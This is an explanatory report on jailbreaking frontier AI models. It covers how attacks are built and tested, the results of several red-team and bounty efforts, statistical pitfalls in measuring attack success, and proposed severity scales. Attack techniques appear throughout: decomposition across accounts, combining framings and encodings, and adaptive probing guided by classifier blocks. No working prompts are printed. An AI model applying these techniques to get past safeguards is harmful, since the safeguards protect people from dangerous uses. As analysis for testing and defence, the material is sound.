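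A service can respond by judging an account's whole history, which Brown and colleagues found promising, but one person can use several accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that no analysis of the requests can fully solve this problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a task. They may belong to three strangers with innocent purposes, or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the service receives exactly the same messages in both cases, no rule can distinguish them.

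Attackers are easier to spot when honest users keep recognisable accounts and attackers have to open new ones, because a new account is then a warning sign. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from being blocked. In their experiments, an attacker who adapted succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach. They suggest linking accounts to real identities, making new accounts costly, or controlling what users can do with the answers, none of which relies on the text of the requests. Identity checks and account bans can therefore stop attacks that a better classifier could not.

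### Is complete resistance impossible?

The claim that complete resistance to jailbreaks is impossible can only hold for models that are generally useful. A chatbot that can only return answers from an approved list resists every jailbreak, but it is of little use. Nobody has proved the claim for a real product such as Fable 5, though researchers have proved several narrower results about idealised systems.

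Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved component with weight α and a well-behaved one with weight 1 − α:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight on the bad component, small. The prompt then acts as evidence, and text typical of the bad component increases that component's weight. Suppose each such sentence doubles the odds of bad behaviour. Starting from one in a million, 20 sentences bring the odds to about even, and 27 bring the probability to about 99%. If further training makes the bad component another million times rarer, the attacker needs only about 20 more sentences. In this framework, a long enough prompt makes bad behaviour likely for any α above zero.

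Getting α to zero is hard because common training methods make harmful outputs less likely without removing the model's ability to produce them, as *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) explains. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) adds that, under certain mathematical assumptions, blocking every way to turn a refusal into an answer places demands on the same components that produce useful answers. All of these arguments concern the model itself, so a separate classifier might still stop the prompt.

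There is also an impossibility result for classifiers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model can exist for which no prompt filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones if it runs much faster than the model. The harmful request is hidden in a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that takes a set amount of computation to open. The filter runs too briefly to open the puzzle, so it cannot see the request that the model will read. The proof shows only that such models can exist, and the researchers concede that theirs is contrived. It also does not rule out safeguards that read the model's internal signals, as OpenAI's activation classifiers do.

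*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) makes the most sweeping argument, that a filter judging meaning must allow everything or nothing. If a user may hold a secret code and the model can write in any code, any innocent-looking output could be an encoded forbidden one. Taken literally, the argument is too broad, because a code that turned a cake recipe into a weapon design would already have to contain the design. The realistic case is encrypted output. A service can refuse to release text it cannot read, though this makes it somewhat less useful to honest users.

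CNAS says that all models are vulnerable in principle because "no model generalizes perfectly". That is a good reason to expect errors, but an error helps an attacker only if the attacker can find it and it involves harmful content. Wide safety margins are meant to make errors involving harmful content less likely.

AISI wrote in early 2026 that it had jailbroken every model it had tested. About a month earlier, according to CNAS, testers had spent 1,700 hours on an Anthropic system and found narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. Dutt and colleagues found that stronger filtering reduced harmful outputs but never eliminated them. Their filters relied largely on keywords and simple rules, so the result is weak evidence about the best classifiers.

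Real jailbreaks are evidently easier to detect than Ball's puzzles. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found that jailbreak prompts leave recognisable patterns inside several small open models. In one model without its usual refusals, they used these patterns to block 78% of jailbreak attempts while preserving normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

No one has proved whether a language model can be made completely resistant to jailbreaks, but the record gives developers no reason to count on it. In the dispute over Fable 5, the White House demanded that bypasses be eliminated, which no developer has shown it can do for a generally useful model.

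### How much resistance is enough?

CNAS argues that developers can harden their defences enough to keep successful jailbreaks to a minimum. Glukhov and colleagues are pessimistic about filters, but they also say that computer security specialists often use access controls and monitoring to manage problems they cannot solve.

Whether a safeguard is good enough depends on what an attacker could do without the guarded model. Brown and colleagues define uplift as the share of harmful tasks an attacker completes with the guarded model, minus the share they complete with a weaker model that has no safeguards. If a jailbroken model completes 35% of the tasks and a free open-weight model completes 30%, the uplift is only five percentage points. By this measure, a safeguard is good enough when the uplift is close to zero. Better open-weight models reduce the uplift from an existing product over time,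 while a stronger new model can make a previously adequate safeguard inadequate.

Uplift does not measure how much money and effort an attack takes. AISI's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers cost about $330, a price that would deter almost nobody. But it took 660,000 queries, and AISI notes that repeated flags on a standard OpenAI account would probably have led to a ban. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method, even with AISI's help. The protection came mainly from account enforcement and scarce expertise, and AI agents that design attacks may make that expertise less scarce. Most of the money and effort goes into finding the jailbreak. Once a working prompt is public, others can reuse it with almost no money or effort until the developer blocks it.

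The number of successful jailbreaks a developer can tolerate depends on the harm they could cause. Against common fraud or simple malware, slowing attackers down and raising their costs prevents some crimes even if other attackers succeed. Safeguards against the creation of a pathogen that could start a pandemic need to meet a much stricter standard, because one success may be too many. They would have to ensure that even a skilled and patient attacker with several accounts will probably be caught before collecting all the help they need.

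## How safeguards are tested

Nobody can prove that a safeguard will hold, so developers test it by red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Some outside groups run similar tests on any model they can buy access to. The published results are hard to compare because the testers may have had different tasks, levels of access and standards for success. These differences could explain why one team reports no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours and another reports finding one in six hours.

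### From forbidden task to published result

A test begins with a list of tasks the model must not do. The model should refuse each one when asked plainly but be able to complete it without safeguards. Otherwise, a failed attack may only mean that the model lacked the skill. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose cybersecurity tasks, such as exploiting a flaw, building ransomware and taking over a target system, that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete.

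The wording of the test requests matters too. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that compares the safeguards of different companies' models, compiled 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers avoided requests that become harmless once someone deletes the bad intention. For example, a question about getting a gun to shoot a crowd becomes a question about getting a gun, and a jailbreak that gets an answer to that has achieved very little. Half of the requests state a harmful aim openly. The rest are technical requests with no stated aim. Outside specialists checked that these had little legitimate use, but they agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where industry uses many of the same procedures.

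Next, the developer decides how much access to give the testers. An ordinary account gives them the same access an attacker would have. The developer can also let them send thousands of automated requests, rewind a conversation after a block, or continue after an ordinary account would have been banned. Extra access helps testers find weaknesses sooner, but it makes the test less like a real attack.

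Then they attack, by hand or with software. FAR.AI assembled 67 building blocks, such as fictional framings, personas and text encodings, from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can form more than 100 million jailbreaks. Its software tried 1,000 random combinations, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each one on eight requests per domain. If a jailbreak worked on at least half, FAR.AI tried it on 24 new requests, and if it again worked on at least half, on all 72 in the domain. FAR.AI called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those 72.

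Someone must then judge whether the output is both forbidden and useful. In cybersecurity, a program can often do this by running the attack. ExploitBench uses this method to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit for the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's classifiers flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, after an average of 27 turns, so a model can do a fair amount of work before it is blocked.

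Nobody can safely check a biological answer by following it, so testers rely on specialists or on AI judges.

Testers finish by writing a report, which should state which version they attacked. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a case where this mattered. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of work. The jailbreak succeeded on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had flagged, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from verifying the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to safeguards OpenAI has since changed.

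### Who does the testing

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic tested its safeguards using its own staff, contractors, AISI and bounties, which pay people for successful attacks. The model's system card reports the results for the cybersecurity safeguards.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |
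| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, some multi-step agent work |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one attack, about five on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks, none universal |
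| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single-turn answers |

Internal teams have the most access and can repeat a test easily. Anthropic built its automated attacker from a version of Opus 4.7 that does not refuse requests, and let it rewind after a block and split tasks into parts. This attacker completed 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with default safeguards. That comparison is more informative than the 5% alone because the attacker and tasks stayed the same. But Anthropic decided that the remaining 5% did not indicate a significant weakness, a judgment outsiders cannot check.

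Contractors bring new methods, though the developer usually chooses the tasks and publishes the results. AISI chose its own approach, but it depended on Anthropic for early access and had little time for testing.

Bounties attract many people with different ideas, but participants drop out when nobody wins. Anthropic moved its private bounty to hourly pay partly to keep them engaged. Gray Swan, which ran the bounties with Anthropic, let participants write the system prompt and use other models for help, but they could not automate attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind after a block. The roughly 1,000 hours came from the public bounty, whose target was Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's safeguards included a separately trained activation classifier, so the result is good evidence about Fable 5's defences but does not test them directly.

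In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. AISI's account of its own testing, printed in the system card, is less reassuring. Within hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. About two days later, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an agent's task. The testers could not reliably get the model to complete a long task, but they were still modifying the attack when Anthropic released the model.

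Both accounts can be true because they define "universal" differently. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, AISI researcher Davies reserves the word for jailbreaks that help with harmful processes requiring many interactions. FAR.AI requires only that a jailbreak get single answers to 75% of the requests in one domain. AISI's first jailbreak might have met FAR.AI's definition, but AISI gave no success rate.

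### Attack success rate

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a forbidden answer. It depends heavily on how many tries each request gets. If each try has an independent 1% chance of working, and testers count a request as broken when any try works, the expected rate rises from 1% with one try to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) with 100 tries.

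*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) shows that repeating plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, gets more of them answered. Vicuna, an old open-weight model, answered 58% of the requests when each was sent five times and 98% when each was sent 80 times. GPT-4o's rate rose from 7% to 11%. An attack that uses 80 tries can therefore look much better than one that uses five, even if its technique adds nothing. Luo and Han give competing attacks of the same type an equal number of queries.

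A low attack success rate can also obscure how many attacks succeeded and how serious they were. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports on automated attacks against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, but even a 1% success rate would mean about 78 answered requests. The rate alone would not show whether those requests concerned petty fraud or nerve agents.

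### Hours to the first universal jailbreak

Another measure is how long skilled testers need to find a universal jailbreak, which better reflects how much work an attacker faces. According to Davies, the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were barely more resistant, and Davies credits the gains to investment in safeguards.

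Reported testing time usually starts when the testers get access, so it excludes the years they spent developing their methods. It also depends on who the testers are. The public bounty's 1,000 hours were spread across many people, some of whom probably repeated each other's failures, whereas specialists did AISI's six hours of testing on GPT-5.5. AISI warned against using its testing time on Fable 5 to compare models, because it had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

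Anthropic expects its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. The GPT-5.5 safeguards that AISI first tested would not have met that standard. Fable 5's result is harder to classify because AISI partly succeeded within hours but still could not reliably control long tasks after about two days.

### Money per reliable jailbreak

FAR.AI reports cost in dollars, which lets readers compare companies. It tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of July 13, 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks earlier.

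| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average spend per jailbreak found | Estimated cost of a first jailbreak, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |
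| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200 |

The gap between the two pairs of models is too large to be a product of the method, and the ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions. The dollar figures are much less certain. FAR.AI's public summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), states that Grok and Gemini "each broke for under $300", but this is the average spend per jailbreak found. Estimates for finding a first jailbreak, which allow for near-duplicates and the cost of confirming it works, start at $307 for Gemini. An attacker who skipped the cheap early screening would pay between $1,900 and $6,200. All these figures exclude labour and are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software.

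The summary also says that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every domain, but the full report lists no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

The $14,200 figure is a statistical minimum, not the amount someone spent to break in. It is roughly the cost of screening a third of the combinations FAR.AI tried, so a larger test that also had no successes would have produced a higher figure.

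Results like these go out of date quickly. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-chosen universal jailbreaks in biology fell from 10 to zero, while the other domains stayed about as vulnerable or became more so. The July figures therefore cannot be assumed to hold for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. Anthropic's September assurance about Fable 5.1 covers only critical-severity jailbreaks.

### Why automated judges miscount

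Large tests produce far more answers than people can read, so another AI model usually grades them. The crudest grading method just searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every answer without them as a successful jailbreak. This greatly overcounts successes, because an answer can lack those phrases and still contain nothing useful.

AI judges make subtler mistakes. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute these to "jailbreak noise", material in the answer that comes from the attack and is unrelated to the harmful question. For example, a model playing a villain may produce a page of menacing talk without any instructions. Their system first extracts the parts of the answer that bear on the original question, then judges only those. It agreed with human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult answers, all from GPT-4o mini. The labels recorded whether an answer was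 complete and on topic, not whether it would work.

Even a good judge overcounts successful attacks when they are rare. FAR.AI compared its judge with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones. If a judge with those error rates graded 10,000 answers, including 10 real successes, it would find about eight of them and wrongly flag about 230 failures. It would report a success rate of 2.4% when the true rate was 0.1%. If 5,000 of the answers were real successes, the same judge would undercount, reporting about 39% instead of 50%.

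This is a good reason to recheck every apparent success, as the June study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did with a panel of three AI judges. Rechecking removes false alarms but cannot find jailbreaks that the first judge missed.

FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak protects against overcounting, because scattered false alarms cannot reach it. Undercounting is the bigger risk, because FAR.AI's judge missed a third of real successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. They evidently are not, since 10 jailbreaks met the threshold in biology on Grok 4.3. Still, the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

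### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A jailbreak can lower the quality of the answer it obtains. For example, a model may do worse at the actual task if the prompt also makes it work through a cipher or keep up an elaborate role. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax, and a large one would make many jailbreaks less dangerous than they look.

In the Anthropic study *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance models lose when jailbroken. They applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models answering multiple-choice science questions, mostly in biology. They tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its score on average. Opus 4.6, thinking at maximum effort, lost 7.7% and still beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on every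 test. Stronger models lose less partly because they can decode ciphers that weaker ones can't.

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, AISI's automated method, was the strongest attack on Anthropic's classifiers. It got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology prompts past the classifier, depending on the model, and lowered the score of Opus 4.6's answers by only about 2%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it misleads the classifier while leaving the question itself unchanged.

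Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. Performance fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on those that needed recall, and in a preliminary trial on an agent task, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by about 40%. This matters most in cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes many steps. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model worse, which is sensible because the loss shrinks quickly in stronger models. Timm and colleagues cite the finding to defend not checking whether their jailbroken answers were accurate. It is weak support for skipping that check on Grok and Gemini, because Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude.

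### What zero successes can show

When testers find nothing, statistics can put a limit on how often an attack succeeds. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

With 95% confidence, then, the success rate is below about 0.3%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts.

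A success rate at that 0.3% limit would still give an attacker a 95% chance of at least one success in another 1,000 attempts. FAR.AI's 1,000 random combinations produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but the test cannot rule out that 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations, or 300,000, would work.

The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures. For example, someone who tries 1,000 random codes on a lock with a six-digit code will almost certainly fail, and the calculation will correctly show that random guesses rarely work. But if the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, an attacker who listens can find each digit in at most 10 tries and open the lock in at most 60. A test that only counts how many random codes open the lock would miss this weakness.

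Boundary Point Jailbreaking is guided by whether the safeguard blocked the last request. FAR.AI left such methods out because they cost too much to run across its whole test, but omitting them can hide weaknesses. None of the 1,500 combinations it tested was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though AISI had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI's updates in between may explain part of the difference.

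Skill matters even without feedback. Against Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of those the expert chose. A limit calculated from random attempts would have been badly wrong for that expert.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's January 2026 test, in which red-teamers made 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If the attempts were independent, dividing three by 198,000 would put the success rate below about one in 66,000. But the red-teamers were learning as they went, and people build a universal jailbreak over many attempts.

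A better test lets skilled attackers adapt and records how far they get. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying Boundary Point Jailbreaking against Fable 5's safeguards on Opus 4.8. It got some single answers and made limited progress on agent tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This test is probably better evidence of how the safeguards hold up against an attacker who learns than the 100,000 bounty attempts are. But five days is short for a method that took another expert weeks to reproduce.

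## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

Red-teaming measures how hard a safeguard is to bypass. After someone bypasses one, the developer and sometimes a government must decide how much it matters. The word "jailbroken" is little help in that decision because it covers both a model that points out a flaw that free scanning software would also have found and a model that writes working attacks on previously unknown flaws.

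In early July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks, hoping it would let developers and governments discuss them "in consistent terms". Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies were helping to write the scale. They borrowed the idea from software security, where flaws in programs have been graded for about twenty years.

### The software precedent

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The basic score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, for example whether they need a password, and how much damage they can then do. Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021, was in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of Java programs use to keep logs. An attacker could take control of a server from anywhere, without an account, by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Log4Shell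 scored the maximum of 10, as Proper Sky's *What the 10 means on a CVSS score* recounts.

CVSS has worked well as a shared vocabulary but much less well for deciding what to fix. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an essay by a security practitioner, cites research in which choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The basic score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the internet.

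Other systems now fill some of these gaps. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to Resilient Cyber, its third version let organisations cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work. CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, has replaced CVSS with a decision framework called SSVC to determine what federal agencies must repair. SSVC uses factors such as exploitation and exposure to produce a recommended action instead of a number.

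### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic calls its version Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It covers only cybersecurity, and a grader scores each finding on four axes.

| Axis | What the grader asks | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
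| Breadth | On how many targets, tasks or types of attack does the technique work? | A single flaw (scores 0) | Many different targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into a running attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (scores 0) | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

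The grader first scores capability gain. If that score is zero, grading stops and the finding is rated CJS-0, or "Informational". Otherwise the grader adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level, from low (CJS-1) through medium and high to critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

The grader may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic would allow an increase when a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software. It would also allow one when a jailbreak will take a long time to patch or becomes much worse in combination with others. Anthropic says these examples are not a complete list, but it is odd that they leave out evidence that criminals are already using the jailbreak, given the experience with CVSS.

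Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, not skill with language models, which is scored under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting can therefore still get the top score for capability gain. Unreliable output lowers that score. If the model produces 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker needs the expert judgement that the model was meant to replace.

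Discoverability counts towards the total, so a powerful technique known only to one discreet team might not be rated critical. Anthropic's September assurance about Fable 5.1 covers only critical jailbreaks, so some alarming findings may fall outside it.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with a hypothetical jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell. It assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak gives an attacker something new and extremely valuable. If the technique works only on this flaw, it scores zero for breadth, which lowers the total score. But Anthropic would let a grader raise the severity level for output like this, because it reveals an unknown critical flaw in software that runs all over the internet.

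If somebody uses the jailbreak today, the model finds the same flaw in the same code, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell and anyone can read about it. The capability gain is zero, so the grader records CJS-0 without considering how easy the jailbreak is to find or use. Anthropic says the level has changed "because the baseline moved".

Log4Shell's CVSS base score is still 10. The two results are compatible because CVSS measures what an attacker can do to an unpatched server, while CJS measures what the model adds to the tools attackers already have. For a company that still runs the old version of Log4j, Log4Shell is a serious risk, and the jailbreak adds very little to it.

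### The proposals from CNAS and the Frontier Model Forum

A few days before Anthropic's draft appeared, CNAS proposed four axes for the US government to use, three of which roughly match Anthropic's.

| CNAS axis | What it covers | Nearest axis in the CJS draft |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one domain, or many across several domains | Breadth |
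| Depth | Whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation, or long work by an agent | None |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the output is, from abilities already available to severe harms otherwise out of reach | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | Who can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anyone who reads a published prompt | Discoverability and, in part, ease of weaponization |

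Depth is a useful addition to Anthropic's axes. AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 became more serious once it worked for several steps of an agent's task, not just single questions. A grader using only those axes could record that change only indirectly, perhaps as a higher capability gain.

CNAS also distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing a finished prompt. Anyone can paste a prompt, but a published technique such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking may still be hard to reproduce. Anthropic's draft accounts for the same difference with separate scores for how easily an attacker can learn the technique and how much work it then takes to use.

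Under CNAS's proposal, an official would weigh four separate judgements, with no points or total score. This is slower than using a single score but hides less information.

By November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also proposed a way to rate severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely match Anthropic's first three axes, so the Forum probably built on the July draft. Ferreira's headline doesn't mention discoverability or anything like CNAS's depth, but it may not list every criterion.

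The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that each member has already published a framework with capability thresholds, and that a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. A jailbreak scale grades a failure of those safeguards. Ferreira presents the Forum's scale as a proposal, so "high" from one company may not mean the same as "high" from another.

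### What the total means

Adding the four scores gives a point the same weight on every axis. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A secret technique that gives experts a powerful new way to attack one type of software might score 4 for capability gain, 1 for breadth, 1 for ease of weaponization and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 6. A popular prompt that helps with many tasks, but only slightly more than existing tools do, might score 1, 3, 4 and 4 on the same axes, for a total of 12.

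The popular prompt ranks as far more severe than the secret technique. That could be right if thousands of people use the prompt, but most security agencies would surely want to hear about the secret technique first. A grader can correct the ranking by raising the secret technique's level, but no one can lower the popular prompt's, so the scale will tend to overrate widely shared tricks.

There is a reasonable argument for adding the scores from each axis. The expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly the harm it adds per attack multiplied by the number of attacks, and multiplying quantities is equivalent to adding their logarithms. If every point on every axis tripled the expected harm, two extra points would multiply it by nine, whichever axes they came from. A capability gain of zero has to end the calculation because the expected harm is then zero, however many attacks there are.

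Adding the points together works only if someone has calibrated them. Anthropic describes the scale only as "logarithmic in spirit" and gives no evidence that a point of discoverability adds as much harm as a point of capability gain. The axes also overlap. A prompt that works on the first try is easier to find by chance than one that needs skilled handling, so the total may count one property twice.

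Other scales combine their scores differently. CVSS version 3.1 multiplies the factors that make a flaw easy to exploit, adds the result to a separate impact score, and gives zero if there is no impact. *Security risk levels defined*, from the free website-building system Drupal, adds up six metrics to a maximum of 25 points and divides the totals into five bands from "Not Critical" to "Highly Critical". Addition is evidently good enough for telling website owners how urgently to update one product, but a score that might lead a government to restrict a model needs a better justification.

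The security company 0DIN, which keeps the catalogue of jailbreaks mentioned earlier, had already published a formula with explicit weights. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives it as:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, M is the share of tested models it affects, R is the share of subjects it adapts to, and F is the average fidelity of the output. In 0DIN's worked example, a jailbreak scores 6.95 when it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects, and has a fidelity of 80%.

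A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only on the most capable of the ten models, would score 6.65. That is slightly less than 0DIN's example, even if that model is the only one that could give an attacker anything new. The formula suits 0DIN's purpose of ranking tactics across the industry. On Anthropic's scale, the same jailbreak could get the top score for capability gain. Neither number is much use to someone who doesn't know what went into it, so graders should publish the score on each axis alongside the overall level. CVSS scores already come with a code that lists the underlying ratings.

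### Choosing the baseline

If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the grading stops, so the choice of what to compare the model with can matter more than everything else on the scale. Anthropic's examples of existing tools include scanners and public attack software. Its June 30 summary of the scale, which Resilient Cyber reproduces, adds "other, weaker AI models".

It is unclear from the descriptions whether those other models have their safeguards switched on. This matters when one jailbreak works on several companies' models. Each company could record a zero because its own model adds nothing to what an attacker can get by jailbreaking a rival's, and the shared weakness would never count as serious. A sensible rule would compare the jailbroken model only with what attackers can get without that jailbreak.

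Graders can test the baseline by giving other models the same task, as Anthropic did with the finding behind the June order. Such tests are easy to get wrong. Finding a flaw in a million lines of code is much harder than recognising it in 20 lines already known to contain it, so a weaker model that passes the easy version may fail the hard one. Log4Shell would make a poor test today, because a recent model has almost certainly read about it and could name the flaw from memory.

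Another difficulty is that Anthropic scores a jailbreak higher on capability gain if it helps people who already know how to attack computers than if it helps only novices, presumably because experts can do the most damage. Novices can obtain public attack software, but they lack the skill to use it well. If a jailbroken model let thousands of unskilled people use such software competently, the number of capable attackers would rise sharply even though experts gained nothing.

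A moving baseline can also mislead the public. Suppose somebody released an open-weight model with no safeguards that was as good at hacking as Fable 5. Attackers would become much better equipped, and on the same day the capability gain from every cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 would fall to about zero. The low scores would be correct, since patching Fable 5 would no longer protect anyone, but a newspaper reader could easily take them as good news.

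### Agreement between graders

Because scoring stops at zero, two graders who differ by one point on one axis can reach very different results. In the example of the popular prompt, with each axis running from 0 to 4, one grader might decide that the prompt adds nothing to existing tools, score the capability gain as 0, and record an informational finding. Another might decide that it adds a little, score the gain as 1, continue to the remaining axes, and reach a total of 12 out of 16.

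Anthropic published worked examples with the draft, which should help graders apply it consistently, but did not include a test of how often graders agree. Consistent grading is likely to be difficult, because even judging whether an answer breaks the rules is hard to automate. The AI judge in an October 2025 jailbreak benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI, had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. A severity grade requires four finer judgements, and human specialists also disagree, as FAR.AI's reviewers did about chemistry and explosives.

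Measurement could help with some axes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* estimates what a first jailbreak costs, which could provide a rough basis for scoring discoverability, at least for techniques that are not yet public. Graders could measure ease of weaponization by timing several people of known skill levels as they try to use the technique. Capability gain is the most important axis and will probably remain the hardest to agree on.

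### Who does the grading

Researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne, a site that handles such reports, and Anthropic reviews them. A developer is well placed to review jailbreaks itself because it can reproduce them on the right version of the model and search its records for other people using them, often within hours. However, it has a commercial interest in a low grade. The rule against lowering a level prevents the developer from overriding an inconvenient total, but it can still choose low scores on the axes.

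Adam Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so researchers without such contacts probably fare worse.

The draft could make these disputes more bitter. A technique scores zero for discoverability while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential, and gets the maximum score once it is public. A researcher who thinks the developer has underrated a finding can therefore raise its score by posting it online, which the developer should want to prevent.

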